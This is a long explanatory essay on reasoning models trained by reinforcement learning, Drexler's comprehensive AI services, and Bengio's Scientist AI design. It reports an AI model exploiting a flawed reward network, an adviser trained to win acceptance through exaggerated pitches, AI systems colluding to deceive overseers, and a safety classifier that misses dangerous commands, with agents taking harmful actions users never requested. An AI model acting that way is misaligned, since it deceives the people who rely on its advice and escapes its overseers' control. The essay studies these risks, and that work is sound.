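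OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, in 2024, but the Chinese company DeepSeek gave outsiders the first detailed demonstration they could examine. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a model called R1-Zero. The developers started with a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and gave it no worked solutions to copy. Training repeated four steps.

1. The model writes 16 separate attempts at a question.
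2. A program gives each attempt a reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.
3. The algorithm compares each attempt with the other 15 by calculating A = (r − m)/s, where r is the attempt's reward, m is the average reward of the 16 and s is their standard deviation.
4. The algorithm makes the words of attempts with a positive A more likely in future and those with a negative A less likely. It limits the size of each change and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

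Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and ignore the reward for format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, it gets +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

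During training, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. It reached 86.7% when the developers took the most common of several answers. The model's answers also grew much longer and included attempts to check earlier steps and try other approaches. Words such as "wait", "check" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek had not shown the model examples of that style.

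R1-Zero's training provided very little feedback compared with the base model's. It ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts, and a program scored each attempt as a whole. The base model had trained by predicting 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), nearly 3 million for every scored attempt. Barak was right that prediction can use far more data, but this small amount of feedback raised the score on a hard test fivefold.

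The base model's training text already contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including some answers from OpenAI's models that people had posted online. DeepSeek's developers acknowledge that this gave reinforcement learning plausible solutions to select from. They removed text that closely matched test questions, but could not rule out paraphrases. Memorised questions would not explain all of R1-Zero's results, though, since it scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese mathematics contest held after the base model's training data ended.

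R1-Zero learned from the consequences of its own outputs, which is the second sense of agency. It did not need the first, because the only consequence was a score from a program running on DeepSeek's computers. The finished model could not use a calculator or a search engine, so it was still a tool by Karnofsky's definition, though not by Gwern's.

The method also depends on a quick and reliable check, as AlphaGo Zero's did. When DeepSeek trained a model to score well on helpfulness as rated by a second network, the scores went up while performance in programming contests went down, because the model had learned to exploit flaws in the second network. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on larger software projects because testing each attempt took too long, and it saw no large improvement there.

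### Does the training add ability or bring it out?

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts already has some ability to solve it. Reinforcement learning might only make that rare success common. To find out, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

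1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that scores lower with one attempt per problem can score higher with many. In the made-up example below, a base model has a small chance of solving each of two problems. After reinforcement learning, it solves one easily and cannot solve the other.

| | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
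| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The base models could also solve almost every problem that their trained versions could.

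*Primitives and Paths* (2026) points out that lucky guesses could inflate such results, especially when there are few possible answers. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest solved problems by hand. For 24 of 25 in one set, the base model had produced at least one properly reasoned solution. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing rarely produces code that passes every test.

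Other experiments suggest that the base model already had much of the ability. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports a significant improvement in mathematics from training on a single problem, which is very unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) leaves the base model unchanged and uses more computing power on each answer, repeatedly rewriting parts of it and favouring versions to which the model assigns a high probability. The method nearly matched reinforcement learning in mathematics and did better on some other tasks.

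Some of the measured gain also comes from models giving a valid final answer more often. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a run in which a small model's accuracy on its training problems rose from 7% to about 50%, while the share of its attempts with no valid final answer fell from 41% to 3%. But if that 41% had been as accurate as the other attempts at the start, the starting score would have been only 12%, so most of the improvement must have come from something else.

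Even if reinforcement learning only makes a model's rare successes common, it still makes the model a better adviser, because someone with a hard question usually wants one answer. A base model that is right once in 64 attempts is of little use unless the user can recognise the correct answer, and a user who can do that might not need much help. A high pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, matters more when a program can check every attempt.

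Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate another's written solutions, did expand what a model could do. DeepSeek had used R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples, mostly of reasoning, and trained smaller models on them. The one that Yue and colleagues tested beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried. It had learned from a fixed dataset, so it gained its new ability without training on the consequences of its own answers. However, R1 had trained on the consequences of its answers, just as the people who wrote GPT-3's training text had learned partly by trying things. A firm could train one teacher model by reinforcement learning and use its solutions to train many tools, but the tools would still depend on the teacher for new discoveries.

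### Longer training and harder problems

Critics of the 2025 result argue that the training was too short. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) notes that many experiments stop after a few hundred steps, before a model has time to find anything new. R1-Zero trained for over 10,000 steps. ProRL, a proposed remedy, uses more steps and a wider range of tasks, and periodically resets the earlier copy of itself that the model must stay close to. Its supporters claim this does expand what a model can do.

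Shorter training still often gives the result that Yue and colleagues reported. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and its trained version solved 19, so the developers cancelled a longer run. They had not tried the ProRL recipe, and thirty problems are too few to settle the question in general. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) contains evidence for both sides. A small model got 29 school-level problems right only after training, but the base model could solve each of them at least once in 64 attempts. However, when the researchers restarted training that seemed to have levelled off, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%.

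The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can add to a model's abilities comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). The researchers trained a model in a controlled setting where they knew the rules for solving every problem, then set harder problems whose usual solutions exceeded the permitted length. The base model produced practically no complete solutions to the hardest problems even in 1,024 attempts, while the model trained with reinforcement learning solved them reliably in 16. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts improved it faster at first, but the gains soon stopped.

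*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) suggests how reinforcement learning could both add and remove abilities. During training, some problems that the base model had failed in all of 256 attempts became solvable, while others that it had been able to solve became unsolvable. The total number of solvable problems could therefore fall even as the model learned to solve new ones. Chance might explain part of the gain. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row and, without any training, a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. A second experiment avoids this problem by training only on the hardest group of problems, after which the model's overall pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

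Small improvements at individual steps can explain how new abilities appear. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that a long solution succeeds only if every step does. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 70,000 attempts, so 1,024 attempts would give it only a 1.5% chance. If training raises the success rate of each step to 98%, the model completes the proof in 36% of attempts and almost certainly succeeds within 16. It can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

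On this account, much of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. If it means a solution to which the base model gave zero probability, reinforcement learning may never add one, because it can only strengthen what the model happens to try. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that four training methods produced no improvement on a path-finding task that the base model never solved by chance, but all four succeeded on an easier version that it solved about 20% of the time before training. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that new behaviour may appear mainly near the limit of what a model can already do. Prediction would then determine where reinforcement learning can start, and reinforcement learning could gradually extend that limit.

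### When the model can use tools

Unlike mathematics problems, many questions do not contain all the information needed to answer them. To find the birthplace of the director of an obscure film, a model may have to search for the director's name and then for that person's birthplace. It cannot write the second search until it has seen the result of the first.

Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied both the number of attempts a model had and the number of rounds in which it could use a tool and see the result. With more attempts, the model trained with reinforcement learning increased its lead over its base model, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics. Yue and colleagues had suggested that the lack of repeated interaction might explain their result.

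This is better evidence for Gwern's argument than R1-Zero is, because here the system learned by choosing actions that determined what it saw next. Zhai and Shao found the effect on tasks that require combining several steps the base model cannot combine by itself. The effect is a benefit of training a model to use tools, not of giving tools to a model that already knows how to use them.

A model can also use tools without having much power over the world. Search engines and calculators, for example, only return information. A developer could let the model search freely but require approval before it sends a message, spends money or alters a file. The model would still get most of the benefit of tools on questions that need only information. It would benefit less when working on software, where it learns whether a correction works by making the change and running the program, although it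 can do this on a separate copy.

### How the forecasts have done

In 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were new, people on internet forums revisited Karnofsky's 2012 forecast and Gwern's from 2016. One participant thought both camps had been fairly wrong. In this person's view, single systems had become useful for far more things than supporters of tools had expected, yet they were extremely non-agentic, and the participant would have expected such general ability to require agency. Another thought Gwern was winning, because developers were trying to turn text generators into agents as fast as they could.

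A third said they would admit to having been very wrong if, in five years, the most general systems were still basically autocomplete and could neither take long series of actions without people nor keep learning while in use, despite no agreement to hold agents back. With two years left, agents can already complete tasks that take skilled people hours, so this person was right about the direction.

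| Forecast | In 2023 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: very general AI will arrive as a tool | Mostly right: chatbots answered and people acted | Right about the first stage, but developers now build agents from the same models |
| Gwern: users will come to prefer agents | Too early to judge | Largely right in programming, less clear elsewhere |
| Gwern: systems that learn by acting will be more intelligent | Mostly wrong: the most general systems had learned chiefly from fixed text | Partly right: reinforcement learning adds a great deal, but on top of prediction |

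Nobody can conclusively judge Karnofsky's forecast while people disagree about whether AGI exists. If chatbots count as an early form of AGI, he deserves credit for a forecast that many people who worried about AI thought naive. The view that Tallinn attributed to him in 2011 has held up less well, because it included near-certainty that nobody would use the first AGI to make another kind. Within months of GPT-4's release, developers were wrapping it in scaffolds that made it act.

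Gwern's economic forecast has been more accurate than his epistemic one. He was right that developers would find training systems on the consequences of their actions too useful to give up. But he expected tools that learned from fixed data to fall behind, and in 2023 such tools were the most general systems in the world. Reinforcement learning became powerful in language models after training on prediction had already made them capable.

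Developers build the agents of 2026 on predictors, much as Barak expected, so these agents do not reverse that result. But they show that his "light adapter" can turn a model that suggests a correction into one that finishes the job. Developers can train a model to give good advice about mathematics by using checked answers, without ever letting it act outside the computer. But no program can check advice about running a company, so developers may learn which advice works only after somebody has followed it.

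## Could many narrow AI services do the work of one agent?

Gwern compares one tool with one agent. Engineers could also divide a job among many systems, let some of them act, and train all of them somewhere else. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler called this arrangement comprehensive AI services (CAIS). A service performs a task for a client, such as translating a document or steering a car, with limited time and resources. He claimed that a large enough collection of services, including the service of building new ones, could do everything people hope to get from a single general agent.

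Not all of Drexler's services are tools. He counts a self-driving car as a service, though it acts at every junction without waiting for approval. He wants to leave out lasting, open-ended goals. He also moves training on consequences out of the system that customers use and into a separate development process.

### Improving AI without a general agent

Drexler thought AI would improve itself through the whole process of AI development, rather than inside a single machine. People who worried about superintelligence had often pictured one machine that keeps getting better at rewriting itself and soon surpasses everyone else. AI development consists of many jobs, such as inventing training methods, searching for network designs, building tests and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate these one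 at a time.

By 2017, researchers were using programs to find better network designs and rules for adjusting a network during training, although people still had to define the range of designs to search. Each advance makes the next one quicker, so progress could become very fast without any system modifying itself. Such a process could build a general agent without a general agent directing it.

People can supervise this process without slowing it much. A researcher who performs one of the steps makes the machines wait, but people can set the aims and judge the finished components, or monitor the process's output and computing use, while the work continues. Drexler concluded that basic research could speed up under this kind of supervision. He expected products that affect the outside world to need much closer human involvement.

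This argument shows at most that nobody needs a general agent. Gwern could accept that and still expect the agent to be cheaper or better than the narrow services.

### A drug trial run by services

Drexler discusses an example from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in which people tell a superintelligent system to cure cancer without harming the patient. That instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. Drexler replies that nobody would organise medical research as one task with one goal. He lists the kinds of work involved but doesn't follow a drug from start to finish, so the services and limits below are an illustration of his idea.

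| Service | What it optimises | Limit | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search | Finding relevant results with few false leads | Two hours | Which biological target to pursue |
| Candidate generation | Predicted effect on the target and low predicted toxicity | Three days and a fixed computing budget | Which 20 of 500 compounds to make |
| Laboratory robot | Accurate measurements of those 20 compounds | One week, using only listed chemicals | Whether any compound should go on towards human trials |
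| Trial design | The chance of detecting a real benefit, for a given number of patients | One day | Whether to approve the trial, and at what size |
| Monitoring | Quick detection of side effects with few false alarms | Ends with the trial | Whether to resume or stop after an alarm |

The trial-design service shows how a system can do most of the thinking and leave the choice to someone else. Suppose 40% of patients recover with the existing treatment, and the company wants to know whether the new drug raises this to 50%. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group:

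n = (a + b)² × [p(1 − p) + r(1 − r)] / (r − p)²

Here p and r are the two recovery rates, a is 1.96 for the usual 5% limit on false positives, and b depends on the company's chosen chance of detecting the benefit. For an 80% chance, b is 0.84 and the trial needs about 770 patients in total; for a 90% chance, b is 1.28 and it needs about 1,030. The service can present both designs with their costs and risks. The company, an ethics committee and a regulator then decide whether the extra certainty justifies enrolling another 260 people.

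The monitoring service has more freedom. It might pause all further doses within a minute if serious side effects pass a limit that doctors set beforehand. It acts faster than any committee could, but it has no goal of getting the drug approved, and its work ends with the trial. Only the people who connected the services have the goal of curing the disease. The law already requires human approval at several of the points in the table.

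### Learning in one place and acting in another

Gwern argued that a system learns more if it can act. Drexler can agree, because the system that learns need not be the one that customers use. He thinks people overlook this because a person learns and works with the same brain. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories might still solve difficult problems, and we would still call them intelligent. Similarly, a released version of a program can stay unchanged while its developers use data from all of its use to prepare the next version.

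His main example is self-driving cars. Tesla was then making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. If each drives 30 miles a day, together they cover 3 million miles a day. The fleet would then encounter a hazard that occurs once in 30 million miles about every ten days, while a single car learning by itself would encounter it about once every 2,700 years. The developers can train a new version on the fleet's records, test it and send it to every car.

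A single agent in charge of the whole fleet could pool the same records, so pooling does not by itself favour services. The separate process lets engineers test the new version and refuse to release it, but this delays the correction. With monthly updates, the fleet would meet the hazard about three times before the correction arrived. Gwern's case for learning on the job is strongest in a market where rivals change their tactics every hour, because a month-old program might be useless there.

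Together, the cars and their developers also learn from the consequences of the cars' actions. Gwern made the same point about Google Maps when he called it a secret agent. Drexler's separation does not remove this kind of agency, but it makes the learning happen in steps that people can inspect.

### Fast actions and slow decisions

Drexler concedes much of Gwern's economic claim. He expects competition to put AI in control of what he calls tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles and trading shares, where a person is too slow. But he thinks quality matters more than speed for strategic decisions. A system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can pick one by instinct. A strategy chosen slowly can also allow for fast action. For example, the United States revised its nuclear strategy over decades, but the strategy provides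 for an immediate counterstrike.

In 2022, a reader of Drexler's report applied this to high-frequency trading. With human help, the developers could finish all the learning and make every strategic choice before they switched the program on. The deployed program would only react to patterns in numbers, or even just predict the next number it had to output. A separate process would improve it between versions. This would probably keep most of the speed that Gwern said traders need, but the program would lose money if the patterns changed before the next update.

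Such a program has no lasting goal but can still do harm, as Knight Capital's router did. A service's limits have to include a way to stop it.

Advice brings a different danger, because a service can influence the people who are supposed to decide. Drexler proposes training advisers on how well their advice works *if* the client follows it. Suppose an honest plan would save a hospital $10 million, but its managers would accept it only 30% of the time. A worse plan would save $6 million, but an exaggerated pitch would persuade them to accept it 90% of the time. Training on average results would reward the exaggerated pitch, which saves an average of $5.4 million against $3 million for the honest plan. Under Drexler's proposal, the honest plan scores higher, at $10 million against $6 million, and the adviser gains nothing by being persuasive. Drexler warns that if developers compete for customers,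 the most appealing adviser may still sell best, just as the most popular news is often false.

In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that leaders would keep making even the strategic decisions. He argued that if a chief executive can't improve on one AI's advice or another's execution of it, the owners have no reason to keep the executive. They might then combine the systems and instruct them to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

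The break-even rule for review implies that human leaders will be worth employing for somewhat longer than Ngo suggests. An executive who costs $5 million a year is worth keeping if they prevent more than one $100 million mistake every twenty years, assuming they don't also overrule good advice. Drexler expects leaders to keep their authority mainly because they will want to. That is a fair prediction about people already in charge, but it works poorly for a new firm that never hires human leaders.

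### Too many tasks for special-purpose software?

Nick Bostrom objected in 2014 that the economy contains too many tasks, and that they change too quickly, for anyone to write special-purpose software for each. If so, buyers will want one system that can learn each new task as it comes up.

Drexler's answer is to automate the writing of the software. He pictures a space in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a region, like a tile on a floor. A computer can represent both a task and a service as a list of numbers, and find a suitable service by measuring how close the lists are. If both lists have length 1, a common measure is

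similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …

A request represented by (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96 to a service at (0.8, 0.6) and only 0.6 to one at (1, 0), so the system would send it to the first service. In practice, the lists contain tens to thousands of numbers, but the search is still fast enough. Drexler cites a method that could find the 100 nearest neighbours among more than 10 million lists in milliseconds on one processor.

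If no tile covers the request, it goes to a service that trains new services. A still broader service behind that one might try new network designs and training methods. Both services act as very large tiles that are slow and use many resources the first time, but use few afterwards.

This answers Bostrom's point about the number of tasks better than his point about change. Training a new service takes time and data, and there may be very little data for a task that appeared last week. Ngo added that people use most of the same mental abilities for most of their tasks. If many services need the same abilities, it is probably more efficient to put those abilities in one system, especially one that can pick up a new task quickly without retraining. He thought such a system would be the kind of general AI that people were worried about, rather than a service.

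### What the report missed

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, a month after Drexler's report appeared. A single model that handles many tasks without retraining is much closer to what Ngo described than to a collection of separate narrow services. Drexler had thought it would be surprising if one network design proved best for choosing Go moves, recognising faces and translating French. He also thought it implausible that training one system by reinforcement learning would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving.

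Critics later said Drexler had underrated general intelligence and overlooked foundation models, single large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. Drexler replied that CAIS was always a way of thinking about how to build general intelligence, not a substitute for it. He said the new models had changed his expectations, but he was still not persuaded that the knowledge and skills of a whole society would end up in one undivided network.

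In 2023 Eric Drexler reviewed his 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, section by section. He thought its abstract picture still fitted reality well, but admitted that the technology had turned out very different from what he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems behind specialised services, whereas one general model could now translate, write code and answer medical questions. He now argued that generality makes specialisation easier, because developers can turn a general model into a particular service with some extra training or even just instructions.

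He conceded more on agents. In 2019 he had argued that combining every ability in one agent would make it harder to build. By 2023 he thought language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively. General agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and he thought people would probably build them. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be more valuable than an equally capable group of specialised ones. Language models had also learned an enormous amount without acting, which supports his separation of learning from doing.

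The revised view is easier to defend than the original, but it predicts less. If one model with twenty different sets of instructions counts as twenty services, almost any AI product fits the view. Drexler went further in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, in June 2025, writing that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role".

### The cost of coordination

Dividing a job also means passing information from one system to the next. If a job has ten hand-offs and each has a 2% chance of losing something essential, the job goes wrong about 18% of the time. A service that checks each hand-off and catches three-quarters of the omissions reduces this to about 5%, but the ten checks add to the cost of the job.

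Ngo doubted that some work could be divided among separate services. While writing his assessment of Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, and that impression changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would hold the impression while another wrote the essay. He accepted that an advanced AI might have parts, but he objected to requiring people to specify or even understand what each part does, because systems trained as a whole already did better than ones assembled from human-designed pieces.

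Drexler replies that a single system must do the same work internally, even if the steps are hidden. Separate parts can also learn from more varied experience. A car trained only on roads will rarely see a child run after a ball, but a general model of human behaviour could have learned about it from playgrounds. This is a good argument for having such a model, but a weaker one for keeping it separate, since one large network can also learn from both roads and playgrounds.

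Something also has to decide which service does what. Ngo thought that an overseer that could combine services for any new task would need broad knowledge and might have to carry out plans over very long periods. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. He expected Drexler to reply that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services, in which case the dispute would again depend on how well a divided system can compete.

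Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the report, suggested how services might do long-term work without a long-term agent. One service spends an hour producing a plan, and another carries out the next step. Each has a short task, though the plan may run for years. A critic asked what would stop the first service, if told to plan a cure for cancer, from writing a plan that killed everyone. Shah conceded that a time limit would not. But he thought the problem would be easier to deal with because the dangerous aims would lie in the plan, not in the service, and people or other services can read a plan before anyone acts on it.

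The critic asked why somebody in a hurry wouldn't connect the planner to the executor, give both access to the internet and skip the reading. Drexler hoped society would have time to use advanced services to prepare its defences before general agents arrived. Shah agreed that a lot depended on this and that the arguments for it weren't strong enough to convince everyone. He thought unified agents seemed to work better. The critic's question looks even stronger now, since developers connected GPT-4 to scaffolds within months of its release.

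### Do today's systems have bounds?

From the outside, a modern coding agent looks a lot like the collection of narrow services Drexler described. A scaffold passes the request to a model, which may use a search engine, a testing program and several sub-agents (further runs of a model, each with its own instructions and a narrower job). In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate classifier checks each action. The models normally don't change while people use them, and developers train the next version separately. AI research is also being automated task by task, while people at OpenAI still set the priorities.

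The parts are much less specialised than he expected. A sub-agent is often the same general model as the agent that called it, so its job is narrow because of its instructions and permissions. A translation program from 2019 could not have deleted a company's database, but a sub-agent that translates the comments in a piece of software probably knows how to. The company has to rely on the sub-agent lacking access or not trying.

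Such limits work fairly well, but a system given a bounded task can exceed them. Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. A few of the real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged still contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested.

More checkers would help only if they made different mistakes. Two classifiers that each miss 11% of dangerous commands would together miss about 1.2% if their errors were independent, while two copies of the same classifier would still miss 11%. Drexler relied on such diversity to stop AI systems from colluding to deceive people, and expected it to arise naturally from many separately developed services. It is less likely to arise when a company builds the worker, the planner and the checker from one model.

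The owner can also loosen these bounds by changing a setting. Under Drexler's original description, a company that wanted its translation system to manage its servers would have had to train another system. Now it can give the same model a longer time limit and a password to the servers.

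## Could an AI that only predicts match an agent?

Drexler wanted to separate learning from acting, but many of his services would still act. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI has a core that only estimates how likely statements are to be true, and its developers would never train it on the effects of its answers. If ordinary code could carry out any actions a task required, such a system might do an agent's work without a dangerous machine at its centre. Gwern's epistemic argument implies that the core would fall behind agents because it could not learn by acting.

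### The 2025 proposal

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described a system with two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses them to give probabilistic answers to questions. The system keeps many theories and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data. Suppose one theory has a weight of 90% and gives a bridge a 20% chance of failing in a storm, while another has a weight of 10% and gives the bridge a 90% chance of failing. The system would report 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 90% = 27%. If it used only the more likely theory, it would report 20% and understate the danger.

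They had three uses in mind. Scientists could use the system to suggest hypotheses and experiments. Companies could use it as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's proposed action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Researchers could also ask it whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent safely, and how.

Science seems to require an agent because someone has to do the experiments. Bengio and colleagues would have the system choose experiments by how much they are likely to reveal, and let people carry them out. The expected information from an experiment with two competing theories is

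G = H(m) − [w × H(a) + (1 − w) × H(b)], where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here a and b are the chances of a particular result under the first and second theories, w is the weight of the first theory, and m is the weighted average of a and b. H measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit.

In the earlier example of headaches and tablets, someone told to take the tablet has an 80% chance of a headache that day if the tablet causes headaches, and a 50% chance if it has no effect. If both theories have equal weight, m is 65% and one day of the experiment provides about 0.07 bits of information. Another day of watching provides none, because both theories predict the same record. A system that had never run an experiment could therefore rank this one above any amount of watching, and a doctor could decide whether to run it.

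There are too many possible real-world experiments to score each one. The 2025 plan was to train a generator to propose informative ones, using results simulated from the system's own theories. The generator would practise choosing experiments without affecting anything outside the computer.

### From claims to probabilities

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave a more detailed design and a mathematical argument for its safety. The training data would record written statements as claims made by a particular source, so that the system doesn't pick up writers' aims along with their words. One of the paper's examples is a record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The record is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and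 proven statements would enter the data as facts.

A neural network called the Predictor then estimates the probability that X itself is true. It treats the truth of X as one possible cause of people's statements about it. Suppose a new drug has a 20% chance of working, and a magazine would report that it works with probability 90% if it does and 30% if it doesn't. After one such report, the probability that the drug works is

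(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

A second magazine with the same record raises the probability from 43% to 69% if it investigated independently, but doesn't change it if it only copied the first.

To take account of such possibilities, another network, the Explainer, proposes hidden causes that might matter. Here it might propose that the second magazine copied the first. The Predictor estimates how likely each explanation is and how likely X would be if it were correct, and the system combines the results:

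P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

where z stands for each possible explanation. If the chance of copying is 60%, the answer is 0.6 × 43% + 0.4 × 69%, or about 53%. The Predictor can also answer immediately, without the Explainer. If its immediate answer was 80%, its probabilities would contradict each other, and the training penalises such contradictions.

The best ordinary language models already avoid most contradictions of this kind. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven current models short problems with a hidden cause and asked for each probability in a separate conversation. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer differed by less than 2 percentage points on average from the answer implied by the model's other probabilities. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro contradicted themselves more, even when Potash reworded the questions. Consistent answers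 can still be wrong. On Potash's scale, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were about four times as far from the truth as from the answers implied by its other probabilities. The comparison used only 95 problems, but it suggests that consistency alone would give Scientist AI little advantage over its strongest competitors.

It is harder to ensure that "X is true" keeps its ordinary meaning inside the Predictor. If every historian repeats the same mistake, "X is true" and "historians would say X" explain the records equally well, so the Predictor might learn to treat them as the same. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the ordinary meaning because it must also explain measurements, translations and contradictory reports, and because one fact can explain many separate statements. They treat this as an assumption that needs testing, and say they have only partly solved the wider problem of getting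 a model's answers to reflect everything it has learned.

### What the guardrail releases

Before releasing an answer from the Predictor, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability p of a specified harm, first if the answer is released and then if the system gives no answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by at least a limit that the designers chose.

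If the limit is 0.5, the scaffold would withhold an answer that raised the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, because that would increase the log-odds by 0.70. It would release an answer that raised the chance from 1% to 1.2%, which would increase the log-odds by only 0.18.

Many small risks can add up to a large one. If the system released 20 answers that each added 0.2 to the log-odds, a 1% risk would become about 36%. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume that the guardrail limits the risk of the whole series, which a limit on each answer does not guarantee. They also assume that saying nothing is the cautious choice. That is reasonable when someone asks how to make explosives, but not when a doctor asks for help with a patient who has stopped breathing.

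### Training for accuracy without rewarding influence

Consequence-invariant training never rewards or selects a model for the effects its deployed predictions have on the world. This rule exists because a forecast can cause the outcome it predicts.

Imagine two versions of a Predictor that forecast whether struggling banks will fail. Left alone, each bank has a 30% chance of failing. The first version forecasts 30%, and customers stay calm. The second forecasts 95%, customers rush to withdraw their money, and 95% of the banks fail. A common way to score forecasts is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and survival as 0, so lower scores are better. The first version scores 0.21 and the second about 0.05. If the developers kept whichever version had been more accurate after release, they would keep the second, even though its forecasts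 caused more banks to fail.

The rule forbids the developers from choosing a version in this way, from using reinforcement learning that rewards a model for real-world results, and from training on whether users liked an answer. They also may not reward a version for effects they merely expect it to have. They may still train the Predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers. They may also record what happened after a version's release and train the next version on those records, as they would on any other data.

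In the bank example, a forecast of 30% would be accurate if announced, and so would a forecast of 95%. The Predictor would report what follows from each announcement, and the scaffold would choose which to make by a rule people had written in advance, such as preferring the less harmful one. As *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out, the problem of choosing between such forecasts remains, but it arises in the scaffold rather than the Predictor.

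Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. If we swap the labels "heads" and "tails" for an unpredictable future coin toss throughout the Predictor's answers, a training step should produce the same result as before, with the labels swapped. A method that favoured Predictors for bringing about heads would fail this test. They have not yet worked out exactly how this definition relates to the plain rule, and they say it is difficult to check by observing a system's behaviour.

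### The safety bound

Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, its answers would raise the log-odds of a specified harm beyond a limit that the designers consider acceptable. The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, so a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm when it mattered. Their main theorem states that

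P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define the two quantities, they sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by loss, a measure of how far a Predictor's answers are from the ideal probabilities. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the share of dangerous Predictors within a band. The trained Predictor's chance of being dangerous is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, and therefore overall.

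Suppose one Predictor in a billion is dangerous before training, and training multiplies that share by at most 50. The chance of a dangerous result is then at most 50 × 10⁻⁹ = 5 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 20 million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 10⁹ × 10⁻⁹ = 1, which is uninformative because no probability is greater than 1.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either number in practice. They expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many mistakes that fit together. In their example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and severely harming 100 users requires 100 wrong safety judgments per user. If a randomly chosen Predictor had a 1% chance of making each mistake, independently of the others, the chance that it made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

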